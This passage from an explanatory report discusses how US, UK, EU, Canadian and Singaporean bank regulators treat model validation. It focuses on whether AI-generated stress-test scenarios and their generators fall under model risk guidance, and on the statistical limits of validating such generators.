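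The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the testing component as a matter of proportion. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. Three other components also bear on generated scenarios:

- **Data governance** may cover synthetic data that the system creates, including where the data came from and whether they are representative.
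- **Performance monitoring** may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- **Model risk management** may take account of non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different outputs.

Because of non-determinism, a validator who changes an applicant's race needs to run each version more than once, to separate discrimination from random variation.

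Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no new obligations for banks. It is written for the OCC's own examiners. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the three agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models, so broader expectations may follow.

### Rules outside the United States

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is closer to the 2011 US position. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks with approval to use internal models for capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to test a model's performance on both past observations and plausible scenarios, and to use sensitivity analysis to find the limits of acceptable performance. This endorses invented cases more clearly than anything in SR 26-2, though a bank may still write the scenarios by hand.

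The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. A lender that tested its system by searching for altered applications would therefore have to decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor takes the opposite approach to scope from the US agencies. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. An international bank could therefore have to apply formal model controls in Toronto to a language model that its US supervisors leave outside their guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines in November 2025 that would also cover generative AI and AI agents.

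In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. These tests would examine how firms and markets cope with a shock involving AI, such as many trading programs selling at once. They could reveal that firms depend on the same systems, but they would not measure how often a particular lender's model is wrong about applicants.

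### When the generator is also a model

A scenario generator can itself contain errors, so the bank may also have to validate it. The table applies the wording of the two US definitions to the kinds of programs used in the experiments.

| Program | 2011 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Search that alters loan applications | Unclear, because it produces cases instead of estimates | Unclear, for the same reason |
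| GAN that estimates market losses | Covered | Fits the definition, but may count as excluded generative AI |
| Language model that writes recession figures | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Code that converts a recession into a portfolio loss | Covered | Covered if complex enough |

The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance listed stress testing among the uses of models, and counted methods with qualitative inputs as models if their output was quantitative. Under the 2026 wording, a bank could treat a language model that writes scenarios as outside the guidance but still have to validate the code that turns those scenarios into losses. In Soleimani's pipeline, that code contains the assumed link between growth and share prices, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as the language model.

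How much validation the generator needs depends on what the bank wants to conclude. If a search finds an application that a credit model approves only because of a false income, a validator can check that case directly, even if the generator is poor. But a failure rate, value at risk or expected shortfall calculated from generated cases is only as reliable as the generator.

The amount of real data limits how well anyone can show that a generator is reliable. Suppose a validator has 30 years of monthly data that the developers did not use to fit the generator, and all 360 months resemble something it produces. If the months are independent, then by the rule of three the validator can be 95% confident that the generator misses no more than about 0.8% of real months. In practice, the developers would have used much of the history, so the validator would have fewer months and a looser bound.

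Choosing a more extreme scenario does not necessarily make up for this uncertainty. The OCC warned in 2011 that an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong. For example, a bank might prepare for a daily loss of 5% because its scenario generator produces larger losses on only one day in 1,000. If larger losses actually occur on one day in 100, they are ten times as frequent as the bank expects.

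Using one generator to test many models also risks missing the same weakness in all of them. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should consider aggregate model risk, including the effect of relying on common data, assumptions or methods. If a bank tests 50 credit models with a generator that never produces scenarios with payment holidays, all 50 can pass and then fail together when a government introduces payment holidays. A second generator fitted to the same loans would probably have the same gap.

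Generators bought from vendors are harder to check because the vendor may not disclose its code or training data. In 2011 the OCC advised banks to find out what data a vendor had used and whether the data represented the bank's own situation. The 2026 guidance also applies to vendor products, including data, parameter values and complete models. A regional lender that buys a generator trained on national loan data should therefore compare the generator's output with its own borrowers before drawing any conclusion from a test that finds no failures.

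A bank can avoid part of the problem by validating a fixed set of scenarios. Staff can save 200 scenarios from a language model, check the arithmetic and plausibility of each, and reuse them whenever a credit model changes. Since they have reviewed each scenario, it no longer matters that the language model would write different ones if run again. The bank still can't estimate a failure rate from the saved set, and the set becomes less useful as developers learn what it contains.

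### Surveys of practice

In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 responding firms said they already used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years. "Using AI" includes anything from a tool that summarises documents to a model that rejects loan applications, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of how many firms have a lending or trading model that needs testing.

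An earlier survey by the same two authorities, *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), also covered validation. Two-thirds of the 106 respondents used machine learning, and the most common ways of validating it were monitoring outcomes and comparing models with benchmarks. The two surveys don't reliably measure growth in use, because the first covered machine learning and the second AI, and different firms answered. The results on validation also predate the widespread use of language models. There appear to be no published figures on how many firms test their models with generated scenarios.

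Even a reliable figure for adoption would not show whether the tests work. Suppose a survey found that firms using generated scenarios had an average of 400 models and 12 serious model failures a year, while other firms had 50 models and three failures. The firms using scenarios would have four times as many failures, but half as many per model. The scenarios might not be the reason for the lower rate, since firms with 400 models probably also have larger validation teams and more data. The Bank of England's 2020 survey on the pandemic has a related limitation, because a bank with poor monitoring may not have noticed harm to its models.

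A survey would be more useful if it recorded how many models each firm had changed, restricted or rejected in the past year because of a generated scenario, how many of those changes later proved unnecessary, and how many failures the firm's scenarios had missed.
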